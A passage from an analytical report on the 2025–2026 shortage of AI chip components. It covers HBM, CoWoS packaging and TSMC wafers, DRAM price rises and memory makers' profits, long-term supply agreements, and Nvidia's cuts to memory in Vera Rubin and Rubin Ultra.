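Over the full year, growth in American demand mattered much more. The four designers spent about $19 billion more on HBM in 2025 than in 2024, while everyone else spent about $3 billion less. The restrictions increased the American share, but they also removed rival buyers, which should, if anything, have made HBM easier for American companies to get. This benefit was probably limited at first. Epoch AI thinks most of Samsung's December shipments were HBM2E, an older type that Nvidia's newest chips do not use.

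Export controls on finished accelerators had the opposite effect, because they left HBM in chips that Nvidia could not sell. In April 2025 new rules stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 of them. At the end of 2025 it also had about 700,000 H200s in stock that it hoped to sell in China. Those H200s contained nearly 100 million GB of HBM, enough for 340,000 B300s.

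The United States later began to license H200 exports on condition that they would not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI lists checking this condition among the uses of its dataset. Exporting H200s already in a warehouse meets the condition, because their components cannot go into anything else. Building more H200s for China would take HBM and packaging capacity from other accelerators.

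### What AI companies spent on each component

The four designers' spending on components more than doubled in a year, and HBM accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Processor dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

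Epoch AI found that HBM rose from 52% of component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. If only the cost of HBM is uncertain, the ranges are 48–56% and 60–67%. If the costs of all other components are also wrong in the opposite direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. The increase is more certain than this overlap suggests, because an error in the method would probably affect both quarters in the same way.

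These are the costs of making accelerators. They exclude networks, buildings and AI servers, including the servers' ordinary DRAM.

A component's share of the cost is a poor guide to how scarce it is. Packaging's share fell from 19% of spending to 15% over the two years, although it was the scarcest component for part of that time. HBM's share rose largely because designers put more of it in each chip.

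### Whether a high share means a binding constraint

Phones and laptops do not use HBM, so accelerator designers would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. Much the same is true of CoWoS packaging.

The inference is weaker still for HBM because of how Epoch AI measured supply. It based its total on memory makers' revenue, which includes only the HBM they sold. The four designers' share would therefore have been 97% even if SK hynix had made a third more HBM than it could sell. The packaging total is TSMC's capacity, whether or not TSMC used it, so the 16% outside the designers' 84% share could include idle lines.

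AI chip designers' low share of advanced wafers does not rule out a wafer shortage, because TSMC's advanced production lines were already busy with chips for phones, PCs and networks. Epoch AI called wafers a "softer constraint" because AI chip designers could outbid other customers for them. To double their share from 10% to 20%, they would have needed a ninth of the wafers going to other customers. They could not have doubled their HBM supply this way, because other buyers had only a tenth of all HBM.

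Showing that HBM limited production requires evidence that customers wanted more of it at the going price and that the other components sat unused for lack of it. The evidence of unmet demand is strong. SK hynix and Micron said they could not meet all their customers' orders. Some of those orders may have been inflated, but Epoch AI also cites reports that customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the lithography machines. Those offers are more convincing than the orders, which customers could inflate at little expense.

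Prices are less helpful for identifying the limiting component, because those paid for HBM in 2025 were set before the general memory shortage. Chiam, Xie and Wang reported in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026) that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or exceeded those on contracted HBM. They expected that buyers who wanted more HBM would have to pay more for it, and that this would become clearer in the negotiations for 2027.

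Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of HBM, or about two weeks of its purchases. That is an ordinary reserve for a manufacturer with costly production lines to keep running, so Nvidia could have held it even during a shortage.

The evidence that a shortage of HBM left other components unused is mixed. In each quarter from April 2025, the four designers did not use 14% to 17% of packaging capacity. Companies that Epoch AI did not track, such as Meta and Microsoft, may have used some of it, and Epoch AI thinks some was idle while TSMC was expanding. However, Epoch AI notes that stocks built up only for a simpler type of CoWoS. Supply of the type that Blackwell chips need stayed tight, so packaging may have kept limiting production of Nvidia's main product after packaging supply had eased on average.

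### The case for processor wafers

Chiam, Xie and Wang ranked memory behind TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, which they called one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, if not the biggest. They described packaging as "tight but easing". Most accelerators sold in 2025 used TSMC's older 5-nanometre processes. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving to 3-nanometre processes, where they had to compete with phone and PC makers for wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

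This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 10% to 12%, which covers an earlier year and both generations of wafer. Epoch AI also expected advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia moved to its next accelerator, Rubin.

TSMC's own statements support the case. On its January earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should ignore everything else (TSMC 2026). But customers have good reason to say this to any supplier they want to build more, and they may have told memory makers the same.

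TSMC's spending is better evidence, because the company had a lot to lose by overbuilding. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced that it would bring three more 3-nanometre factories into production, in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. He expected supply to stay very tight in the meantime.

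Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* blames the shortage on TSMC's earlier caution. The company's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, as the hyperscalers' spending rose sharply, and a new factory takes two to three years to build. The essay quotes Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta as saying that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply. Those statements don't show that TSMC was the limit, because a shortage of HBM would have had the same effect on the four companies.

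The shortages also affect each other. HBM needs TSMC's wafers too, since some of its base dies use the 3-nanometre process. Expensive memory raises phone prices, which reduces phone sales and frees processor wafers for AI. Wei had seen little sign of this in January. TSMC mostly makes chips for high-end phones, whose buyers care less about the price of memory. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips.

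Those Rubin chips would need about 200 million GB of HBM, about 5% of the year's demand as estimated by Chiam and colleagues. They also calculated that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free enough DRAM to equal nearly 80% of HBM demand in bits. But HBM takes three or four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits, so the freed factory capacity would meet only 20% to 27% of HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues thought a 10% to 15% fall in device sales was more likely.

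### Packaging through the rest of 2026

Packaging remained scarce in 2026, though packaging lines should have stood idle if a lack of HBM or wafers had been the only limit. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, had thought a packaging shortage unlikely that year, partly because export restrictions would reduce sales of AI chips to China. It forecast that TSMC's packaging capacity would be 88,000 wafers a month by December. In April TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported shortages of both 3-nanometre wafers and CoWoS. In July Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

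But investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) expected the packaging shortfall to shrink from about 20% of demand in June to about 10% by the end of the year. In August TSMC's head of packaging, Jun He, said the company was "getting very close" to meeting demand and named memory and the substrates under the chips as key bottlenecks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Other companies make those components, and memory makers also tended to stress the shortage of their own products.

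*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity were all still short in September, and describes TSMC giving Amazon more 3-nanometre capacity. TSMC was considering a 20% increase in its packaging prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

Suppliers' planning could explain why several components were scarce at the same time. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC sizes its packaging capacity to match the wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would be useless without more wafers. If every supplier plans this way, none builds much more capacity than the scarcest component allows, and all can truthfully report being sold out. In that case, more HBM might have raised output by only a few per cent before packaging or wafers became the limit.

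Epoch AI's estimates cannot show which component limited production in 2026. In late November, its *AI chip components documentation* still covered only the period up to the end of 2025, before most of the move to 3-nanometre accelerators and HBM4. Epoch AI can also revise the chip counts behind the estimates. When it lowered its assumption about Broadcom's profit margins, its estimate of the number of Google TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36% because more of them were now newer models. Newer models usually carry more HBM, so a similar revision could noticeably change the memory shares even if the number of chips hardly changed.

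## 2026: how memory makers responded

Memory makers could add little output in 2026, whatever price they charged. New cleanrooms take too long to build, so TrendForce expected the makers to rely mainly on moving existing lines to newer processes, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). They raised prices, sold much of their future output under multiyear contracts, and usually supplied cloud companies first. Phone and PC makers bore most of the shortage.

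### Contract prices

TrendForce's quarterly series covers conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM. The table combines figures from TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), the Evertiq article, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The index uses the midpoint of each range.

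| Quarter | Change in contract price | Type of figure | Index (July to September 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | +45–50% | Forecast | 148 |
| January to March 2026 | +93–98% | Reported afterwards | 288 |
| April to June 2026 | +58–63% | Forecast | 463 |
| July to September 2026 | +13–18% | Forecast | 535 |
| October to December 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast | 601 |

By this measure, conventional DRAM cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as in the summer of 2025 (5.5 times using the low end of every range, 6.6 using the high end). Prices more than tripled in the first half of 2026 and then rose much more slowly.

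TrendForce's forecasts can be far off. It first expected memory prices to rise 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, then raised this to 90–95% in early February, in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026). The final figure was slightly higher.

Other reports gave steeper increases for the following quarters. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial website, put them at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, which together would have raised prices 2.5-fold. But the industry's DRAM revenue only doubled between the first and third quarters, while shipments grew a little. The series in the table implies an 85% price rise over the same period, which fits the revenue much better.

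In October 2025 buyers with contracts paid $8.70 for a DDR5 chip that holds 16 gigabits. By the following September they paid $48, according to Fortune figures cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. A laptop with 16 GB of memory needs eight of these chips, so the cost of its memory rose from about $70 to $384.

In October 2026 the price of an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip for PCs reached a record $27.50, up 5.8% in a month. The newer, faster DDR5 chip had cost $24 a gigabyte in September. DDR4 had become more expensive than DDR5 because the largest makers were abandoning it.

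### Revenue up 369%

Counterpoint estimated that world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was close to $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Shipments measured in bits grew about 4% from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Many accounts set the two growth rates side by side, which suggests that nearly all of the year's revenue growth came from prices. Because the rates cover different periods, using them to calculate the year's price increase gives about 350%, which is too high.

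A better estimate requires shipment figures from a year earlier. Counterpoint had expected DRAM production to grow by 24% in 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soared up to 50% in Q4*. If third-quarter shipments grew by that much, revenue per bit rose about 280%, to 3.8 times its level a year earlier. Counterpoint put the quarter's average price at $1.90 a gigabit, so the average a year earlier would have been about 50 cents.

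TrendForce reported that revenue grew 24.5% in the quarter. With 4% more bits, that means the average price rose about 20%, above the 13–18% TrendForce had forecast for conventional DRAM. Either the forecast was too low again or the product mix had changed, since Samsung was shipping more of its expensive HBM4.

### Revenue and profits

TrendForce's estimates show how the revenue was divided. The figures are in billions of dollars and come from Evertiq's reports in June and December and from *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

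| Company | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 19.3 | 37.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 |
| SK hynix | 17.2 | 28.0 | 38.6 | 55.3 |
| Micron | 12.0 | 21.8 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Nanya (Taiwan) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Whole industry | 53.6 | 97.0 | 154.7 | 192.6 |

DRAM revenue was $444 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about twice the $223 billion that had been projected for all memory sales in 2025.

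Most of the extra revenue was profit, because a wafer costs about the same to make whether its chips sell for $9 or $48. SK hynix made a record operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, a margin of 80%, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Samsung's operating profit for the whole company was 107.4 trillion won, also a record. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecast that the three main makers would earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

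SK hynix, the leader in HBM, at first gained least from the price rises. Its share of DRAM revenue fell from 32% at the end of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce cited falling HBM contract prices as one reason in the first quarter, and the high proportion of HBM in SK hynix's shipments in the second. Goldman Sachs had predicted in July 2025 that HBM would get cheaper in 2026, and it did, at least at the start of the year. But the bank wrongly expected this to hurt SK hynix, whose other products became several times as expensive.

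### Why makers favoured server memory

In the year to the third quarter, revenue rose 500% for DDR memory and almost 400% for LPDDR, while HBM revenue nearly doubled, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). HBM's share of all DRAM revenue therefore fell by more than half, even though HBM had helped to start the boom.

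Counterpoint attributed the change to AI agents, which run programs, search files and call other software between generating passages of text. A server's ordinary processors (CPUs) do much of that work. AI data centres used to have four GPUs for each CPU. By late 2026 the ratio was two to one, and Counterpoint thought it might approach one to one. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation of racks also has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as before.

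Server memory also brought in more revenue per wafer than HBM. The DDR5 chip cost $48 in September, or $24 a gigabyte. A wafer yields three times as many gigabytes of DDR5 as of HBM, so at that price a wafer of DDR5 would bring in about six times as much as a wafer of HBM sold at the $11.90 a gigabyte that Goldman Sachs had forecast.

The real gap was probably smaller, because large customers pay less for DDR5 than the price of that chip suggests and because HBM prices were rising again by autumn. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, said in October that HBM4 was heading towards $4 a gigabit. But even at that price, a wafer of HBM4 would earn about 30% less than a wafer of other DRAM sold at the average price of $1.90 a gigabit.

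This made the shortage harder for AI chip designers to avoid. They had secured HBM by paying more than phone and PC makers would pay for the same wafers. By 2026 their largest customers were also bidding for server DRAM, which gave memory makers a reason to put fewer wafers into HBM. Annual contracts protected HBM supply for the time being, and SK hynix was still adding capacity for HBM4.

Even server customers could not get the exact products they wanted. In the fourth quarter, memory makers were producing more of the smaller server modules that customers had asked for, but shortages of other components and of packaging and testing capacity limited production, according to 蘇 (2026) in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. Cloud companies ordered extra server modules after signing long-term agreements, and TrendForce considered these orders the main reason for the third-quarter price rise.

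Some of this demand was stockpiling. In its *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026), TrendForce found that server buyers were "aggressively accumulating inventory" so that a missing part would not stop them from assembling machines. As in autumn 2025, orders therefore exceeded what buyers were using, by an amount nobody could measure.

### Phone and PC makers

In the first half of 2026, phone makers had little choice but to accept suppliers' quotes "almost unconditionally", according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). In the third quarter they began to resist, and mobile DRAM prices rose by only about 8–13%. They could resist because they were selling fewer phones and had stocks to use up, not because supply had improved. Memory makers were still moving capacity from phones to servers.

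In December 2025, IDC cut its forecast for smartphone shipments in 2026 from 1.2% growth to a 0.9% fall, and in February 2026 it cut the forecast again, to a 12.9% fall. TechRadar reported that phone and PC shipments had fallen by about 20% by the third quarter. Samsung's phone and network division made an operating loss in the same quarter that the company as a whole made its record profit.

Cheap phones were the most exposed because their low prices left makers less room to absorb the cost of memory. But memory had become a large cost even in expensive phones. Counterpoint estimated in January that it could make up 20% or more of the cost of parts in a flagship phone with 16 to 24 GB of DRAM. In 2025, its share in Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max had been a little over 10%.

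The share was higher in PCs. HP told investors in February 2026 that memory and storage would account for about 35% of the cost of its PC parts that year, up from 15–18% a few months earlier. If the other parts cost the same, a rise from 16.5%, the midpoint of that range, to 35% means that memory and storage became 2.7 times as expensive and all the parts together 28% more expensive. A PC maker could absorb the increase, raise its prices or install less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) found buyers switching to modules with lower capacity. Some PC brands also considered going back to GDDR6, an older graphics memory, to save money.

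PC makers kept ordering memory, even though very expensive parts were likely to reduce their laptop sales in the fourth quarter, because they expected memory to be even scarcer in 2027. Memory makers had delivered the quantities they promised to PC makers and module makers during 2026, but TrendForce warned that the supply for PCs could shrink the following year as capacity moved to servers.

Companies that buy chips to make memory modules had the weakest position. Gerry Chen, general manager of the Taiwanese module maker Team Group, said in September that module makers had received notices from their suppliers (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). In October, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*).

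The 30–50% fall probably describes what the leading makers would deliver to module makers and similar customers after serving those with agreements. It cannot be a forecast of total output, because TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter and a fall that large would have shut down much of the electronics industry.

During the year, memory makers reportedly allotted buyers 60–70% of what they had asked for. Double ordering may make the shortage look worse than it was. Rationing by a fixed percentage also rewards buyers who exaggerate their needs, since a company that orders only what it needs goes short. This is one reason makers prefer contracts that oblige customers to buy.

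### How long-term agreements work

In long-term agreements, makers promise customers a quantity of memory and get some protection if demand falls. SK hynix's agreements typically run for five years, and their prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer.

In an example with invented numbers, a cloud company agrees to buy 10 million GB a year at the market price, but never for less than $12 or more than $24 a gigabyte. If the market price rises to $30, the customer pays $24 and saves $60 million that year. If it falls to $8, the customer pays $12, or $40 million more than it would on the open market. The customer also has a duty to buy the full quantity, so if it takes only 6 million GB, it still has to pay at least $48 million for the other 4 million.

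With a prepayment, the customer pays part of the price before it receives any chips, and the maker deducts that amount from later bills. The maker can spend the money on a factory without borrowing, and the customer stands to lose the prepayment if it backs out.

By late 2026, price ceilings applied to nearly half of the DRAM volume customers bought, according to TrendForce. This was one reason prices rose more slowly at the end of the year. It also means the average increase understates how much prices rose for buyers without a ceiling. If half the volume was capped and its prices did not change, an average increase of 12.5% would require prices for the other half to rise by 25%.

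SK hynix said in its October results that it had signed agreements with 14 major customers, including the large cloud companies, and that these agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Ganglani's Fortune report, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026), cites the same figure from the company's earnings presentation.

Other statements made SK hynix sound more fully booked. Burch wrote in February that its orders were full through the end of 2027. Both statements can be true, because an order for one year's delivery is not a long-term agreement. A customer can try to reduce an annual order, but a customer with a duty to buy has to pay. Some accounts in the autumn described SK hynix as sold out through 2029, which is true only if one counts deals it was still negotiating.

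These contracts increase certainty but not supply. If SK hynix promises half of its output to 14 customers, only the other half is left for everyone else, however much they offer. The agreements could therefore worsen the imbalance in 2027, as Han expected in the September report, even if the makers produced more chips that year.

The agreements also do not remove the risk of a slump. The customers are large AI and cloud companies whose spending would probably fall at the same time. If their spending fell, SK hynix would have to choose between enforcing the agreements and keeping the goodwill of companies it depends on for later orders. If SK hynix agreed to renegotiate, the floor price would protect it less than the contracts suggest.

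### New factories

In the short term, makers produced more DRAM in their existing factories. According to Burch, Samsung introduced newer processes and announced in November 2025 that it would convert some NAND flash production in South Korea to DRAM. NAND flash was also scarce, so the conversion helped DRAM buyers but hurt NAND buyers.

The main new factories were scheduled to start on these dates. Micron gave the Idaho date in December 2025, and Samsung announced its date in November 2025.

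| Factory | Planned start |
|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | Already producing, with full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first phase | Opening in February 2027, full-scale operation later that year |
| Micron, first new plant in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | 2028 |
| Micron, New York | 2030 or later |

M15X was the only one of these that could help much in 2026, and SK hynix was using it to make more HBM4. The company expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter.

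Counterpoint nevertheless expected the main new factories to produce nothing before 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). This seems to contradict the dates for Yongin and Idaho, but a plant that starts its first wafers in mid-2027 might sell small quantities at the end of that year and large ones in 2028.

SK hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, about a third more than in 2025. Some AI firms offered to help pay for new production lines, which would reduce memory makers' risk but could not shorten construction by much.

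### CXMT

China's CXMT grew faster than any of the three leading makers. TrendForce estimated CXMT's revenue at $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $14.6 billion in the second, up 99%. Counterpoint put the company's share of world DRAM revenue at 9% in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier. The market grew 4.7-fold over that year, so CXMT's revenue must have grown more than eightfold, to about $18 billion.

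Higher prices explain most of this. If CXMT's prices rose by about 60% in the second quarter, in line with TrendForce's series, its shipments grew by about 24%. Shipments may have grown less than that, because CXMT had been charging less than Samsung and could raise its prices faster to catch up.

Phone and PC makers could not count on CXMT to fill the gap left by the Korean companies, because it too was moving production to profitable server memory. TrendForce estimated that CXMT's server revenue had overtaken its phone revenue for the first time. Chinese suppliers' server shipments were growing rapidly because of domestic demand and government policies that favour local products. CXMT could still ease the shortage elsewhere, since a Chinese cloud company that buys from CXMT competes less for Korean chips.

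CXMT's share fell by one percentage point in the third quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint thought it might stay under pressure as rivals shipped expensive HBM4. CXMT had no comparable product to sell to the leading accelerator designers, so its growth did little to relieve the part of the shortage that most directly limited AI chips.

Smaller Taiwanese companies benefited from the older products that the leading makers had dropped. Nanya's revenue more than quadrupled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and Winbond's increased fivefold, to $1.5 billion. Together they still had about 3% of the market.

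### Whether makers held back supply deliberately

Memory makers earned record profits while their shipments barely grew, which led to accusations that they were keeping chips scarce on purpose. Burch quoted an industry consultant who called the price rises "literally free money" because makers were earning twice as much without building new factories. Burch herself mainly suspected OpenAI. The accusation against the makers had some precedent, since Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) agreed in 2005 to plead guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices.

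SK hynix's use of its profits partly supports the charge. It made about 180 trillion won in operating profit in the first nine months of 2026 and planned to invest 40 trillion won over the full year, less than a quarter of that profit. In October it announced that it would return 100 trillion won to shareholders. It also said it would keep the scale and timing of future investment flexible, which leaves room to build less. However, much of the shareholder payout came from a one-off gain on its stake in Kioxia, and Evertiq reported that investment would rise significantly in 2027.

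There is little sign that makers were hiding finished chips to drive up prices. TrendForce found suppliers' inventories at historic lows in the second quarter, when withholding stock should have made them high. DIGITIMES reported manufacturers restricting shipments in October, but a company that is short of chips for one customer normally limits what it sends to another. Counterpoint also forecast that output would grow 24% in 2026, well above the mid-teens growth in demand that Micron had planned for two years earlier.

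The more serious charge concerns investment. Even if makers had doubled their construction budgets in January 2026, few of the new factories would have produced anything that year. Supply in 2026 depended instead on the cuts of 2023 and 2024, which were public and followed large losses. In *The Chip Insider®* (2025), Hutcheson of TechInsights described the shortage as in some ways "a classic reversal" of the 2023 chip glut.

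Makers have good reason to fear another glut, because overbuilding has bankrupted several of their competitors. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009 and Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012, both after prices collapsed. Patel and colleagues write that prices now depend more on how much capacity the industry adds, because newer processes no longer reduce the cost per bit as quickly.

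Investors also feared that AI spending would slow. Because of this, SK hynix's shares were still down by more than half from their mid-year peak at the end of October, despite the company's record results. Citing market conditions, the company also postponed its plan to raise money for expansion by listing Solidigm, its American storage business, on the stock market.

Makers could also restrain supply without any secret agreement. Suppose that adding 5% to the world's DRAM supply would cut the price by 20%. Samsung, with 38% of the market, would have to raise its output by about 13% to add that much, and its revenue would fall by about 10%. CXMT, with 9%, would have to raise its output by about 55%, but its revenue would grow by 24% because its rivals would bear most of the loss from lower prices. A large maker therefore has much less reason to expand than a small one.

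The evidence fits such caution better than a conspiracy, but doesn't rule one out. Either way, the effect on a phone maker without a long-term supply agreement was much the same. These agreements could weaken memory makers' incentive to hold back, because a maker that has sold half its output at a guaranteed minimum price has less to lose if prices fall. Whether they do will be clearer from how much the makers invest in 2027, when most of them will choose their capacity for the end of the decade.

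## 2026: how AI firms and chip designers responded

Large AI companies could outbid phone makers for memory, but memory makers had almost nothing left to sell them. Chip designers therefore put less memory into each machine, and engineers looked for ways to serve more users with the same amount of memory. Some AI companies also limited how much customers could use their services.

### Paying more and offering to build factories

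At the end of April 2026, Microsoft told investors to expect capital spending of $190 billion for the year and attributed $25 billion of it to rising component costs. *Memory efficiency becomes AI's constraint* (Peddie, 2026) puts the increase over the previous year at a little over $70 billion, or more than 60%. About a third of the increase therefore reflected higher prices rather than more equipment. The $25 billion covers all components, so memory accounts for only part of it. Meta said at the same time that it was "striking deals throughout the supply chain" to secure parts.

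Some customers offered to invest in SK hynix production lines reserved for them, six people told Reuters. Three said customers had offered to buy equipment such as lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. One proposal was for the new plant at Yongin. The sources did not name the customers. The Korea Times carried the Reuters story as *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026).

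SK hynix had plenty of cash and was wary of these offers. A customer that paid for a line could expect lower prices in return, and SK hynix would depend on that customer's success. One person said suppliers did not want to "pick a horse" in the AI race and risk choosing the wrong one. More money would not have increased output quickly either. Another source said "available capacity is essentially zero right now," and Yongin was not due to open until February 2027. SK hynix said only that it was reviewing alternatives to conventional long-term agreements. It and its customers were also discussing prepayments of 30% to 40%, a simpler way to help fund expansion.

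By August, Nvidia had agreed a broader deal, a $500 billion partnership with SK hynix's parent, SK Group, under which the two companies would develop several versions of HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E (Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*). SK hynix planned to double its memory capacity over five years, an increase of about 15% a year.

By November people in the industry were discussing the opposite arrangement, in which Samsung and SK hynix would give financial support to their AI customers. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that such support could protect future orders but would expose the chipmakers to their customers' investment risks. A memory maker that lends a customer the money to buy its chips could lose both the loan and the later orders if the customer fails.

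### Phone memory in AI servers

Nvidia's AI servers use LPDDR, a type of memory common in phones, as working memory for their CPUs. Nvidia mounts it on small modules called SOCAMMs. Accelerators can also use it to store data they do not need immediately, which saves HBM.

AI servers that use LPDDR memory compete with phones for the same chips. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration*, a June 2026 press release, forecast that AI servers could overtake smartphones as the largest market for LPDDR between 2028 and 2030. Other AI chip designers were also starting to consider LPDDR.

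Nvidia had planned 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR memory for each CPU in its Vera Rubin machines, but the three memory makers' early plans for 2027 covered only about 60% of what it needed. It decided to halve the amount on each Vera Rubin module. For every 100 modules originally planned, the available memory would fill about 60 at the original amount or 120 at half. TrendForce stressed that Nvidia's total demand for memory had not fallen, since it wanted to ship more modules and also sell CPU-only racks.

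The change reduced the LPDDR in a full rack from about 55 terabytes to 28, while the HBM stayed at 20.7, according to TrendForce. A terabyte of HBM takes three times as many wafers to make as a terabyte of ordinary DRAM, so the rack's HBM uses as much factory capacity as 62 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. The change therefore cut the capacity needed for the rack's memory by 23%, from the equivalent of 117 terabytes of ordinary DRAM to 90. The brokerage GF Securities estimated that the cost of a rack's LPDDR would fall from $1.2 million to $586,000.

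HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) noted that in October Nvidia's documents listed "up to" 1.5 terabytes of memory per CPU instead of a fixed 1.5. Some customers may still get the full amount. Those who don't will have less room for the programs AI agents run and for the caches of paused conversations. Cloud companies and server makers had already made similar cuts to ordinary server memory in the first half of the year.

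### Shorter HBM stacks

Nvidia also considered using less HBM in Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due in the second half of 2027. Until mid-2026 it had planned to use HBM4E stacks with 12 layers of DRAM. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia then began to evaluate eight-layer HBM4E and both eight- and 12-layer versions of the older HBM4. According to TrendForce, this was because memory makers would have too few wafers for HBM in 2027 and it was unclear when 12-layer HBM4E would pass its tests and reach good yields. Several cloud companies were also considering less HBM for their own accelerators.

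Some Rubin Ultra samples had 192 or 256 GB of HBM, according to a report in The Information relayed by Kwon. The current Rubin has 288 GB, and Nvidia had first announced up to 1 terabyte for Rubin Ultra. By September, Nvidia was reportedly moving towards stacks of eight layers (Wang 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). The drop from 1 terabyte probably exaggerates the change in stack height, because the smaller samples may also have had fewer stacks than the product Nvidia first described. Eight stacks of eight 3 GB dies make 192 GB.

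SemiAnalysis argued that this is a good trade, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*. The number of layers mainly determines how much data a stack can hold, while bandwidth depends on the number of stacks and the width and speed of their connections. An eight-layer stack therefore uses a third fewer DRAM dies but can supply data just as fast. For AI companies that mostly run models, SemiAnalysis considered the cost of bandwidth more important than that of capacity.

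The method used earlier for Blackwell Ultra gives a rough test of this argument. The table assumes that a fixed supply of DRAM dies is enough for either 100 accelerators with 12-layer stacks or 150 with eight-layer stacks. Each accelerator has a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second and holds its own copy of a 70 GB model. The short texts have 4,000 tokens and the long ones 128,000.

| All accelerators together | 12 layers, 288 GB each | 8 layers, 192 GB each |
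|---|---|---|
| Short conversations at once | 16,700 | 14,000 |
| Tokens a second, short texts | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Long conversations at once | 500 | 300 |
| Tokens a second, long texts | 34,000 | 37,000 |

Shorter stacks raise output by about a quarter for short texts and a tenth for long ones, but the machines can hold 40% fewer long conversations at once. Shorter stacks also require 50% more processors and packaging, which were also scarce, so they help most when HBM is much harder to get than the other parts.

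TrendForce said Nvidia was prioritizing faster data transfer for Rubin Ultra over selling more units. That speed depends on the HBM generation. HBM4E could carry 14 to 16 gigabits a second on each pin if it arrived on time, while improved HBM4 would reach only 11 or 12.

### The 13% cut in Vera Rubin's bandwidth

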